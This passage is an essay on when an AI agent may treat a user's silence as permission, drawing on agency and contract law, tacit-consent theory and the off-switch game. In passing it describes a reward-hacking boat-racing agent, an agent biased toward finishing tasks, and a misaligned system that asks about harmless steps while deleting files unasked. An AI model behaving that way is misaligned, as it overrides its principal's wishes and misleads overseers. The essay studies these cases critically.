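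A penalty default works only if there is someone it can deter. Betz's employer lost money when he guessed, which gave the firm a reason to train its brokers to ask. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to Be Agents* that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so liability cannot deter it. The rule would have to work through software that blocks the deletion, or through losses that fall on the company responsible for the agent.

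### The robot and the vase

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the theory of incomplete contracts to AI by comparing a contract with a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions during training. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would specify what each side gets for every action in every possible situation. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

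Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons contracts do. Designers cannot think of every situation, and covering those they foresee takes time and money. Some things people value are too hard to describe or measure. OpenAI once used the score in a boat-racing game as a system's reward, and the system learned to spin in circles hitting targets without finishing the race. A 2025 paper, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, extends the argument to language models and concludes that complete contracts are infeasible for them too.

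People also leave gaps in their instructions on purpose, because they expect to know more later. The manager might have left out "Old projects" so that she could decide once someone had looked inside. An agent that filled the gap with what most managers want would be making a decision she had meant to make herself.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier work on AI safety to show how people cope with gaps. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Once it has been trained, someone puts a vase in its path. The robot's reward covers only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, because she understands that the contract implies a term against breaking things. She knows her employer might charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would probably feel ashamed.

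In this example, the worker's stated task, read literally, would let her walk straight through the vase, but the implied term forbids it. People usually cite implied authority to argue that an agent may do more than its instructions mention, but the same reasoning can forbid something the instructions literally allow. An instruction to "delete everything old" might carry an implied exception for the office lease.

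Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not think designers can solve the problem by writing such exceptions into the system, because the right answer about the vase changes if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, and changes again if the patients regard the vase as sacred. They propose building systems that can predict what a community would judge wrongful in the circumstances and that penalize such actions when choosing what to do. This differs from learning one user's preferences, since the norms belong to a group.

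Unlike the box-carrying robot, current language models can often describe these norms. A model asked whether an office should keep signed contracts will give a sensible answer. But general norms don't include the local norms of a particular office. An office might keep client files for ten years because of a promise to its insurer, and an agent will not learn of that promise from knowing how offices usually behave.

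### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies accept in their published guidance that an agent must sometimes act on wishes nobody stated. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model working as an agent is "expected to fill in details autonomously" while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The *Model Spec* (2025) itself includes among its risks a case similar to the shared-drive one, in which a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

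OpenAI's October 2025 version addresses this by having the assistant work out which of its actions depend heavily on what it has assumed the user wants, and check those with the user where a question is warranted. It treats mistakes in carrying out a correctly understood task as a separate risk, which the assistant should reduce partly by limiting side effects and expressing uncertainty.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training and treats as the final authority on its vision for Claude, asks the model to read instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. It recognises that waiting for a person during a long autonomous task can take a lot of time, and says Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question and continuing with something else, or making its choices clear and reversible.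 It also says Claude should take special care before potentially destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

Both approaches would have the agent ask about "Old projects", but they may differ on smaller matters. Whether to sort invoices by client or by date depends entirely on the manager's preference, so OpenAI's test suggests asking her. Anthropic's emphasis on reversibility suggests choosing an order and telling her, since the agent can easily sort them again. But OpenAI also expects agents to fill in details, and neither company gives a formula that would settle the case.

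In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic accepts implied permission for ordinary steps but applies the strict view to riskier ones. The model doing the work may infer what the user wants, while a reviewing model allows its riskier steps only if they fit what the user said.

### Who decides what is reasonable

An agent working alone has to judge whether its own reading of the task is reasonable, and that judgment may be biased toward proceeding because its training may have rewarded finished tasks more reliably than restraint. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" when its reward differs from what people value, because it will pursue that reward at their expense even without an elaborate plan. Such an agent might judge it reasonable to delete a folder simply because deletion completes the job.

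Under Section 2.02, the test is how a reasonable person in the representative's position would understand the principal, given the circumstances and the representative's duty of loyalty. The representative's own confidence does not decide the matter. Betz may have been quite sure that he had understood Leahy, but the court asked what he should have realised.

The test also becomes harder to pass as the stakes rise. In Open Casebook's version of a Restatement example, Adam has authority to buy first-edition gaming books for Paul and may sign a purchase agreement. If the seller adds a clause waiving Paul's right to sue over childhood bullying, Adam may not sign, even though the clause is in the same document. A reasonable person would want much better evidence that Paul had agreed to that. By the same reasoning, an instruction to "tidy the drive" permits an agent to rename a folder, but not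 to permanently delete one that might hold the office's only copy of a contract.

This answers the objection in principle, but courts usually apply the test after the damage is done. Leahy could refuse to pay for his shares, but a judgment in the manager's favour would not restore her files. Courts also compare human representatives with others in the same trade. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents have no such professional baseline yet, so it is less clear what a reasonable agent would have noticed.

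Asking for help might be some evidence that an agent's judgment is sound. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a well-aligned system should be more willing to seek human input, because it loses less, by its own measure, when a person corrects it. But they warn against relying on the number of questions alone. A badly aligned system could ask about the harmless steps and stay quiet about the ones a person would have stopped. For example, an agent that asked the manager about twelve folder names and then deleted "Old projects" without asking would still score well by that measure.

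The agent may also take its idea of what is reasonable from someone other than the manager. Cheong and colleagues note that the company that trained the model, the developer who built the product and the user all shape an agent's behaviour, whereas the law of agency assumes a principal whose wishes the representative can identify. A developer's system prompt, which the manager has never seen, might tell the agent to finish tasks without interrupting the user. Under § 2.01, authority to delete her folder has to come from what she conveyed to the agent, so the developer's instruction does not supply it.

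## The view that silence permits after notice and a fair chance to object

On the third view, the manager can give permission by saying nothing, provided she and the agent both know beforehand what her silence will mean. The philosopher A. John Simmons gives an example, which Di Nucci quotes in *Consent ain't anything*. A company chairman ends a board meeting by announcing that the next one will be on Tuesday at eight rather than at the usual Thursday time. He asks whether anyone objects, and nobody speaks. Simmons holds that everyone in the room has consented, as long as they were awake and heard him, and must now attend on Tuesday.

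Simmons calls this tacit consent, meaning that the board members expressed their consent by staying silent. The chairman's question gave their silence a meaning that everyone in the room understood, so the strict view's objection that silence expresses nothing does not apply. The arrangement also saves work. If a manager would agree to nine of an agent's ten proposals, she has to write only one reply, and the agent does not have to guess about the other nine.

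This view depends on whether the silent person knew what silence would mean, and courts have long argued over that.

### Exceptions in American contract law

Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981), a summary of case law like the Restatements on agency, silence is generally not acceptance, but § 69 sets out exceptions.

One exception covers people who take the benefit of a service they could have refused, when they had reason to know that the other side expected payment. In *Day v. Caton* (1876), a man built a wall that his neighbour would also use, expecting the neighbour to pay towards it. The neighbour knew this, let him finish and then used the wall. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that a jury could infer a promise to pay, but that the inference depended on how easy it would have been to object. A landowner who watches a labourer work in his field day after day,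 and could easily send him away, has probably agreed to pay him. The same inference might not hold if the landowner heard about the work once, in passing, or could have stopped it only with considerable time and trouble. The manager who happened to have the drive open while the agent deleted three empty folders is closer to this second case.

Another exception applies when the person making the offer has indicated that silence will count as acceptance and the other person stays silent intending to accept. John Felthouse's silence about his horse might have qualified. Williston explains in *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept* that both conditions are necessary because people stay silent for different reasons.

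In *Vogt v. Madden* (1985), the Idaho Court of Appeals declined to treat a landowner's silence as agreement. Harold Vogt had farmed Bob Madden's land in 1979 and 1980 under an agreement to split any net profit equally. He told Madden that he planned to grow pinto beans there in 1981. By Vogt's own account, Madden neither agreed nor objected, and Madden later leased the land to someone else. A jury awarded Vogt his lost profit, but the appeal court reversed the award because Vogt had given Madden no reason to think that silence would count as agreement, and nothing suggested that Madden meant it to.

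This exception protects the silent person well but is of little use to the other party, who cannot observe intentions. A manager who reads the agent's notice, approves of the deletion and doesn't reply has permitted it, but the agent cannot tell her apart from a manager who never opened the message.

Previous dealings can also create a duty to answer. Open Textbooks' *Silence as Acceptance* (2016) reprints the standard case, *Hobbs v. Massasoit Whip Co.* (1893), in which a supplier sent eel skins to a whip maker. The company said nothing and kept the skins for some months until they were destroyed, then refused to pay. Justice Holmes reasoned that the supplier could reasonably take this silence as acceptance, because the company had accepted and paid for skins he had sent four or five times before. Holmes agreed that a stranger cannot make people buyers just by sending them goods.

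Vogt made the same argument and lost, because he and Madden had discussed and expressly agreed to each earlier year's arrangement. That history gave Vogt reason to expect Madden to say yes explicitly. An agent should consider its history with the manager in the same way. If she has answered every previous question, her failure to answer this one suggests that she hasn't seen it.

Finally, people who treat offered goods as their own may have to pay for them. In the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Austin v. Burge* (1911), a man's father-in-law had ordered him a two-year newspaper subscription, and the paper kept coming after it ended. The man twice paid a bill and told the publisher to stop, but he went on collecting the paper from the post office and reading it. The court held that he owed the subscription price, so his conduct outweighed an express refusal. The 1970 statute on unordered merchandise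 has since reversed that result for much of what arrives by post. The exception also fits the shared drive badly, because the manager takes nothing from the agent by continuing to use files that already belonged to her office.

### Opt-out forms at work

Employers' opt-out forms are more like an agent's notice than the eel-skin case is. Many American companies ask existing staff to take future disputes to private arbitration instead of court, and treat anyone who does not return an opt-out form by a deadline as having agreed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has ruled on several of these schemes, with different results.

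The employer won in the Ninth Circuit's *Circuit City Stores, Inc. v. Najd* (2002). Monir Najd, a sales associate, had signed a form acknowledging that he had received the documents. The form explained how to opt out and what would follow if he did not. He had thirty days to decide, an invitation to consult a lawyer, and an assurance that opting out would not affect his job. The court said Najd's silence showed his assent as clearly as a signature would have, though it conceded that acceptance by silence might be "troubling" in other circumstances.

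In the Ninth Circuit case *Baghdasarian v. Macy's Inc* (2025), Macy's had no signature but had other evidence that its notice had reached employees. It had explained the scheme at compulsory meetings and mailed employees the opt-out form twice over a year. Garineh Baghdasarian said she never received the form. The court did not believe her, partly because ten per cent of the staff had returned it to opt out.

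In *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that Scott Rickes had not assented to an agreement by staying in his job without opting out. Thermo Fisher, a maker of laboratory equipment, had sent four emails to his work address in 2019 and given him forty-five days to opt out, longer than Najd had. Its records did not show that he had opened any of the emails or clicked the link to the agreement. Rickes said that he received a lot of email and had never seen the document before the lawsuit.

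The Macy's and Thermo Fisher decisions are not binding precedent, and they differ on how much an employee's continued work matters. In Baghdasarian's case, the court counted it as further evidence of consent. In an earlier case under Montana law, the Ninth Circuit (2021) held that an employee who merely kept things as they were had not shown any assent.

An AI agent will usually be in Thermo Fisher's position, able to prove that it sent a message but often nothing more. A read receipt would help a little. An acknowledgement from the manager would help much more, even if she said only that she had seen the notice and would think about it. The ten per cent at Macy's suggests also checking whether anyone ever objects. If an agent has sent two hundred notices without an objection, its proposals may all have been good, or nobody may be reading the notices.

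### German merchants and German bank customers

German commercial law gives silence more weight between businesses. Section 362 of the Commercial Code (HGB) applies to merchants whose trade involves handling transactions for other people, such as stockbrokers and freight forwarders. If such a merchant is asked to carry out a transaction of that kind by an existing business contact, or by someone to whom the merchant had offered such services, the merchant must answer without delay, and silence counts as acceptance.

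An American court reasoned similarly in *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway*. A wholesaler sent out a salesman to collect orders, and a customer ordered meal through him. The wholesaler did not respond. The court treated the company's silence as acceptance, because its salesman could have turned the order down on any of his weekly visits and it could have written on any day.

In both examples the duty to answer falls on the side that does the work or solicits the business. A client who hears nothing from a broker may assume that the broker is acting on the request, but § 362 does not let the broker infer anything from the client's silence. In the office, the agent is in the broker's position, so the rule gives the manager a reason to expect prompt answers from her agent but does not oblige her to answer promptly in return.

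The commercial letter of confirmation is a closer match for the third view. After two German businesses negotiate, often by telephone, one may write to the other to record what they agreed. If the recipient does not object promptly, the letter sets the terms of the contract, even if they differ somewhat from those discussed. The rule does not protect senders who knowingly misstate the outcome, or whose letter departs so far from the talks that they could not expect the other side to accept it.

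An agent might send the manager a similar record, such as "You asked me to archive anything older than three years." By analogy with the German rule, her silence would confirm this only if she and the agent had discussed it and she could fairly be expected to check her messages as a business does. The memory systems that Chen and colleagues tested would fail the first requirement, since they stored proposals as confirmed when users had not addressed them.

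Consumers get much more protection, as shown by *XI ZR 26/20* (2021), a ruling of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (the Bundesgerichtshof). The consumer federation that had brought *Planet49* before the same court sued Postbank, a branch of Deutsche Bank, over standard terms that let the bank propose changes to its contracts. Customers who did not object within two months counted as having agreed.

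On paper, the clause met nearly all of the third view's conditions. Customers had accepted terms that gave their silence a meaning, each proposal came with notice and a long deadline, and one letter was enough to object. German payment law even contains a model for such clauses. The court still held that Postbank could not use this clause against consumers. It objected that the clause presumed consent to changes without any limit on their content, so the bank could have used it to rewrite the main bargain, according to the Bundesgerichtshof's press release on the judgment, *Zur Unwirksamkeit von Klauseln* (2021). The federation had also argued that customers had no real choice because they could only accept a change or end the contract, according to *German High Court rules against deemed consent in general T&Cs* (2021), a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

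The federal government told parliament in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/31426* (2021) that it believed the whole industry used such clauses. After the ruling, banks had to obtain customers' active agreement, and many customers did not respond. The Genossenschaftsverband Bayern, which represents cooperative banks in Bavaria, complains that this has left the status of many contracts unsettled. A group of legal scholars called for legislation in *Ressourcenschonung im Bankbereich* (2023). The Federal Court of Justice maintained its position in November 2024, in a case about account fees. It held that customers do not agree to a new charge merely by continuing to use the account, and that they can reclaim the money even if they paid for years without complaint.

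Requiring an explicit yes can still harm people who ignore their post. The Verbraucherzentrale Sachsen, a consumer advice centre, warned that banks would start sending notices that ended the contract unless the customer agreed, so someone who overlooked the letter might be without an account for a time. The rule only determines what happens to people who do not answer. For the "Old projects" folder, this consideration favours waiting, because the folder stays where it is if the manager never replies.

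### An hour's notice, tested against Simmons's conditions

Simmons set out five conditions for tacit consent in his 1976 article "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation", and *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* summarises them. These conditions show fairly precisely what is wrong with a message such as "I will delete this in an hour unless you object."

The situation must make it perfectly clear that consent is called for, and the person must be aware of this. The condition is not met if a manager has not read the message. Even if she has read it, she may take it for a progress report, since agents send many of those and the wording does not make clear that the agent will treat her silence over the next hour as her decision.

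The person must also have a definite and reasonably long period in which to object, and must know how to do it. An hour is definite and may be long enough to decide about a folder of duplicate photographs, but the manager would need longer to find out whether "Old projects" contains a live contract, particularly if the colleague who knows is out until tomorrow. A coding tool that waited sixty seconds would fail this condition for anyone who had stepped away from the screen. The message also doesn't say how to object, so the manager might write "hang on" in the team's chat channel, which the agent never checks.

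Third, she must know when the time for objecting ends. "In an hour" could mean an hour after the agent sent the message or an hour after she read it, and if she is on a train, those times might be forty minutes apart. Giving a clock time would remove the doubt, provided the agent has the timestamps to keep to it.

The means of objecting must be reasonable and fairly easy. Simmons illustrates a violation with a board whose members can object only by cutting off an arm at the elbow. Replying "no" is easy, but deciding whether to is harder if the folder holds three hundred files. The agent could make that easier by listing the files that look like contracts.

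Lastly, objecting must not have extremely bad consequences for the objector. The message meets this condition because the worst result of an objection is an untidy drive. It would fail if the agent responded to any objection by abandoning the whole job halfway through.

The message therefore does well on the last two conditions and badly on the first, which is the one an agent can do least about. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) argues that most citizens are in a similar position with their governments. John Locke held that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory. Simmons replies that residence could amount to consent only as a response to a clearly presented "choice situation", which hardly anyone ever faces. Someone who keeps using an agent after it has done something questionable has not faced one either.

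Simmons also separates consenting from behaviour that only suggests a person would consent if asked. If the manager has complained for weeks about clutter, the agent has some reason to expect her to say yes, but on his account she has not yet consented.

Di Nucci is less demanding about awareness. He argues that consent is neither an attitude nor an act, and that the absence of dissent is enough as long as the person has access to dissent and is in a legitimate position to know what is going on. He notes that banks, insurers and phone companies constantly change their terms and that hardly anyone reads the changes. He counts this indifference as consent, at least where the changes are minor, and thinks it might be irrational to spend one's free time reading them all. The German court refused to treat much the same behaviour by bank customers as agreement. The two positions may be closer than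 they seem, because Di Nucci's example concerns changes too small to deserve attention, while the court objected to a clause with no upper limit. On either approach, an agent would have a better case for relying on silence about a folder's name than about deleting the folder.

### Institutions that run on silence

Some organisations treat silence as assent every week and seem content with it. NATO, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) use what diplomats call the silence procedure, in which a circulated draft text takes effect at a deadline unless a member objects.

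Under the OSCE's rules, the chair proposes the procedure at a meeting and states exactly when the period of silence will end. Any state can block the procedure at that meeting. If none does, the secretariat issues an interim text, and a state can still "break" the silence by sending a written objection or amendment before the deadline. The chair then informs every participant in writing whether the decision has passed.

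In the Council of the European Union, the procedure covers only a few matters, including replies to questions from members of the European Parliament, appointments to two advisory committees, and foreign policy business that member states handle over their diplomatic messaging network. Officials have usually negotiated the substance of a text before the period for objections begins.

Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation that maintains open-source programs, use what they call lazy consensus. A contributor announces a change and makes it if nobody objects within a stated time, commonly seventy-two hours. Someone with voting rights can veto a change to the code, but must give a technical reason. The method suits software because version control lets the volunteers reverse a bad change. Publishing a release, which thousands of people may install, instead requires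 at least three positive votes from the project's management committee.

The third example has much higher stakes. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial may begin thirty days after the agency receives the application unless it imposes a "clinical hold". An untested drug can do permanent harm, so this rule shows that silence can sometimes permit an irreversible act. But the FDA employs reviewers to read these applications, and the company must submit its animal studies and its full plan for the trial. The trial also needs an ethics board's approval and the participants' consent, which the agency's silence does not replace.

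In all of these institutions, the members or the law decided beforehand what silence would mean. The notice goes to a named recipient whose job includes reading it, the deadline is fixed, and a short message is enough to stop the decision. An agent that announces a deletion to a manager who never agreed to this arrangement can set a deadline and let her stop the deletion with a short message, but it cannot create the prior agreement or make reading the notice part of her job.

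The manager might tell the agent on Monday that she will check a list of proposed changes by five each afternoon and that it may archive whatever she has not crossed out. The third view and the strict view then nearly agree, because the permission rests on something she said. They still differ on how general such an arrangement can be. The Postbank ruling suggests that it needs a subject, such as archiving, and that "any change I do not object to" is too broad. The manager would also have to make the arrangement herself. If she merely left a pre-ticked box that read "treat my silence as approval" when she installed the software, the permission would still rest on her silence.

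An objection may take only a few seconds to write, but it also carries a social risk. The silence procedure works partly because a government that objects alone risks looking obstructive, so some governments stay silent out of caution rather than agreement. An employee whose boss set up the office agent might be just as reluctant to tell it to stop.

### People who are away, and people with too many notices

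The most obvious objection is that time to object doesn't help someone who can't see the notice. A manager on a twelve-hour flight has no more chance to stop the deletion than if the agent had never written to her. She may be worse off, because a colleague who later finds the notice and the expired deadline in the record could conclude that she let the deletion happen.

Defenders can reply that notice counts only once the manager has received it. The objection period would start only when she opens the message or otherwise shows that she is at work, and it would stop when her calendar shows that she is away. This rule would have protected Rickes from his employer's forty-five-day period. It also removes much of the convenience, because an agent that must wait for evidence that she has read the message could often get an answer in the same time.

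The volume of notices is harder to deal with. A single notice takes the manager half a minute to read, but she may have several agents that each send a dozen a day. She has to read every one to find the few that matter, and if she stops reading, her silence still counts as permission. The diplomatic silence procedure avoids this problem because chairs use it sparingly and delegations have staff to read the notices. An agent can combine its proposals into one daily list and put the doubtful items at the top. It can also leave out steps that the task already authorizes, such as creating an archive folder.

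The most useful reply limits the method to actions that the agent can undo. In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which contrary evidence can defeat. For an agent, this would mean that it could proceed if the manager did not reply to its notice, and she could later defeat the presumption by explaining that she had been on a plane. The agent would then have to put everything back, which it can do only if the action was reversible. After an hour's silence, it could therefore move "Old projects" to an archive and tell her where the folder went, but it could not delete the folder.

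Whether an action counts as reversible depends partly on how long it can be undone. Many file services keep deleted items for about thirty days, which is enough if the manager gets back on Thursday and notices the folder is missing, but not if the folder contains a contract that nobody will look for until a client disputes an invoice next spring. The period for undoing a step has to last until somebody would plausibly discover the mistake, which could be a very long time for a folder that nobody has opened in four years. Moving the folder to an archive with no expiry date avoids this problem. If the office later wants the storage space back, emptying the archive is a new and permanent step, and the manager's silence about the original move does not permit it.

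## The view that silence is evidence to be weighed

On the fourth view, the manager's silence about "Old projects" is evidence of whether she objects, not a yes or a no. The agent should ask how likely she would be to stay silent if she did object. If she reads every message within minutes and quickly stops things she dislikes, an hour without a reply is good evidence that she doesn't mind. If she is on a plane, she would be silent whatever she thought, so the agent has learned nothing.

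People weigh each other's silence as evidence all the time. Someone who emails a colleague about ordering sandwiches and hears nothing will probably order them, but would not sell the office van after the same silence. The strict view gives the same answer whether the manager is on a plane or has read the notice and doesn't mind, even if the agent can see her calendar and has good reason to tell the two cases apart. Weighing the silence lets the agent use what it knows about her and require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

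The view also has a mathematical version, which comes from research on why a machine would let people switch it off.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which is positive if she would be glad of the action and negative if she would regret it. She knows U, but the robot has only a rough idea of it. The robot can act at once, which gives her U, or switch itself off, which gives her 0. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

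Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so she gets the larger of U and 0, and waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the value of acting at once or of switching off, and it is strictly more than both whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

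Suppose there is a 90% chance that deleting the folder would help the manager, worth +10, and a 10% chance that it would destroy something she needs, worth −50. (These numbers are illustrative and not from the paper.) Deleting it at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because she would stop the deletion in the bad cases, so her answer is worth the difference of 5.

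The result depends on the robot being uncertain about what the human wants. As it becomes more certain, its reason to ask shrinks towards zero. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot has less reason to let the human switch it off if it is too certain and knows she is irrational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

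The human's response must also depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot could learn nothing from her, and waiting would never beat the better of acting and stopping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random switch-off to a lightning strike. The silence of a manager who hasn't seen the question is uninformative in much the same way, since it doesn't depend on what she wants.

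### When nobody sees the question

In the game, the human always sees the plan and always responds. A simple extension, which is not in the paper, allows for a manager who might not see the agent's question or might not answer it. Let v be the chance that she sees it, and assume for now that she answers if she does. The agent needs a rule for what to do when no answer comes.

If the agent treats silence as permission, asking is worth v × E[max(U, 0)] + (1 − v) × E[U]. If it treats silence as refusal, the second part drops out, leaving v × E[max(U, 0)]. With a 30% chance that she sees the question, the illustrative numbers give these results:

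| What the agent does | Possible loss of 50 | Possible loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the folder without asking | 4.0 | −11.0 |
| Asks, and treats silence as permission | 5.5 | −5.0 |
| Asks, and treats silence as refusal | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The last two rows differ by (1 − v) × E[U], which is 2.8 in the first column and −7.7 in the second. E[U] is what the agent thought the deletion was worth before it asked. An agent that goes ahead after an unseen question is therefore relying only on the reasons it already had. If the manager was on a plane, an hour's wait gave the agent no new information, even though a log that shows a question, the wait and then a deletion looks more careful than one that shows only the deletion.

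The table assumes that the agent has only one chance to ask, which lowers the value of treating silence as refusal. In the first column, that policy does worse than never asking. But "Old projects" will still be there when the manager lands, and if the agent asks again each day, she will almost certainly see the question eventually. The value of treating silence as refusal then rises from 2.7 towards 9, minus the harm from a few days of clutter. An agent that has already deleted the folder can't improve its result by asking again.

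### How much an hour of silence is worth

Many people reply to a notice only if they object to it. Their silence is then some evidence that they approve, and we can calculate how much more likely it makes their approval with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose an agent notifies each of 10,000 managers that it will delete an old folder in an hour. One in ten would object, and those who approve never reply. Only 30% see the notice in time, and 80% of the objectors who see it reply. Of the 1,000 objectors, 240 reply and 760 stay silent, along with all 9,000 who approve. The chance that a silent manager objects is therefore 760 in 9,760, or 7.8%, which is only slightly lower than the 10% chance before the hour of silence.

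If 95% of principals see the notice and 90% of the objectors who see it reply, 145 objectors stay silent. The chance that a silent principal objects falls to 145 in 9,145, or 1.6%.

These percentages determine how large a possible loss the agent should accept. If a good deletion is worth 10 and the chance of objection is 10%, deleting breaks even when the possible loss is 90. Silence after the poorly read notice raises that figure to about 118, and silence after the well-read one raises it to about 620. A possible loss of 200 would rule out the deletion in the first office but not in the second. The fourth view differs most from the strict one here, because it lets enough evidence justify a permanent deletion that nobody approved.

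Silence can also be evidence of an objection. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 managers approve of a plan and 1,000 object, and that those who approve tend to send a quick "sure" while those who object put off an awkward reply. If 95% of each group see the notice, and 90% of the approvers who see it answer but only 40% of the objectors do, then 1,305 approvers and 620 objectors stay silent. The chance that a silent manager objects is therefore 32%, compared with 10% for all managers.

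Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk, have found that people tend to accept a spoken request at once and to delay a refusal, often with a "well" or an excuse. Felicia Roberts, Piera Margutti and Shoji Takano (2011) played listeners exchanges in which someone responded after a pause of varying length. Speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese all judged the person less willing as the pause grew longer. If an agent asks its manager aloud whether to delete a folder and hears nothing for two seconds, the manager is probably reluctant.

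The finding doesn't carry over easily to written messages. In speech, both people know the other is there, and a one-second pause is long. An hour without an answer to an email is ordinary, and may mean the manager is in a meeting or hasn't got around to replying. The agent has to learn what a particular manager's silence means on a particular channel, and a new agent has no record to learn from.

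### What else she could have done

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) set out a general way for a robot to learn what people want from their behaviour. The robot treats each piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, and works out what it would do itself under each option. It then assumes that the probability of a person picking an option grows exponentially with the value they place on the result. A separate parameter sets how reliably the person picks the better option.

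A person with an off switch can press it or do nothing, in which case the robot continues with its plan. Someone who watches the robot work and leaves the switch alone has made a choice, and the robot can treat that choice as mild evidence that they prefer the plan to stopping. This is about the strongest argument for finding evidence in the manager's silence last month, when the agent deleted three empty folders while she had the drive open.

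Nobody writes down the set of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may get an implicit set wrong and so draw worse conclusions. Silence was the only option for the manager on the plane. If the agent knows this, their formula gives her silence a probability of 1 whatever she wants, so the agent's estimate correctly stays the same. But if the agent wrongly assumes that she could have stopped it, it will count every hour of her silence as evidence in favour of deleting the folder.

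She may also have had an option that the agent left out, such as deciding to look at the folder tonight, which would look the same as approval until then.

Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to how people leave things. In their example, a robot can cross a room by a paved path or over a pristine carpet. People have evidently avoided walking on the carpet, so the robot should too. The "Old projects" folder is similar evidence. Somebody made it, named it and put files in it when deleting them would have been less work, which suggests they wanted to keep the files, at least at the time. Anyone in the office could have deleted the folder in the four years since, and nobody did. An agent that counts an hour of silence in favour of deletion should also count those four years against it.

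### When the agent and the manager know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters, whereas the manager hasn't seen what is in the folder. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which each side has information that the other lacks, and one of its examples involves deleting files.

A human wants to delete some files, and her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Only she knows which. The agent has code that works on just one of the versions, and she doesn't know which version it is for, though the agent does. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Code written for 1.0 fails harmlessly on 2.0, which is worth -1, while code written for 2.0 crashes a 1.0 machine, which is worth -5.

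If the agent always asks, the principal has to answer without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is to say yes if her machine has version 2.0 and no if it has version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the agent instead runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code, the average rises to 1.75, because she no longer refuses code that would have worked on her older machine. So an agent that shares its principal's goals entirely, and works for a perfectly rational person, should sometimes act without asking. Garber and colleagues assume no penalty for asking, so the advantage does not come from saving her time.

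This seems to support an agent that relies on its own judgment, but the example has a simpler remedy. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the agent can tell the human everything it has observed, she can make every decision without any loss. Here it would need only to add which version the code is for. She would then approve the code when it matched and refuse it otherwise, which by the same arithmetic is worth 2. The agent on the shared drive should likewise include what it found in the folder when it asks about it. (Partial information is less dependable. Garber and colleagues show that a limited channel between the two can lead the agent to defer less often than it would with no channel at all.)

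### Predicting the answer

If silence is only one piece of evidence about what the manager wants, the agent could also look at her past decisions and at those of people like her. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tested how well a program can do this. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide whether it could share particular data in various situations, such as passport details with a travel booking service.

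Wu and colleagues then built a predictor that combined a language model's predictions, based on the participant's own earlier decisions, with those of a second system that drew on patterns among participants who had decided similarly. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when they kept only the highest-confidence predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, and the user would still have to answer the rest.

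Participants in the test data said yes to about 69% of requests, so a program that always predicted yes would have been right that often. The predictor's advantage came largely from having a record of the person's earlier decisions. It scored 66.9% without one and 77.7% with answers from one to four earlier queries. It did badly with inconsistent people, and was right only 49% of the time for one participant who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

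The average also hides the errors that matter most here. The program wrongly predicted a yes for 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused. Its accuracy on requests involving a cloud drive was 76.4%, among the lowest for any tool, although there it erred more often towards refusing. The study covered data sharing in imagined situations, where participants lost nothing if they misjudged, so the results are weak evidence of how well a program would predict decisions on deleting an office's files.

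### What courts infer from a principal who did not object

Agency law has long treated a principal's silence about a representative's past acts as evidence. Under section 43 of the first two Restatements of Agency, a principal's acquiescence in a series of acts indicates that the representative may perform similar acts in the future. A comment in the Third Restatement likewise treats acquiescence in earlier, similar acts as relevant to whether the representative had actual authority.

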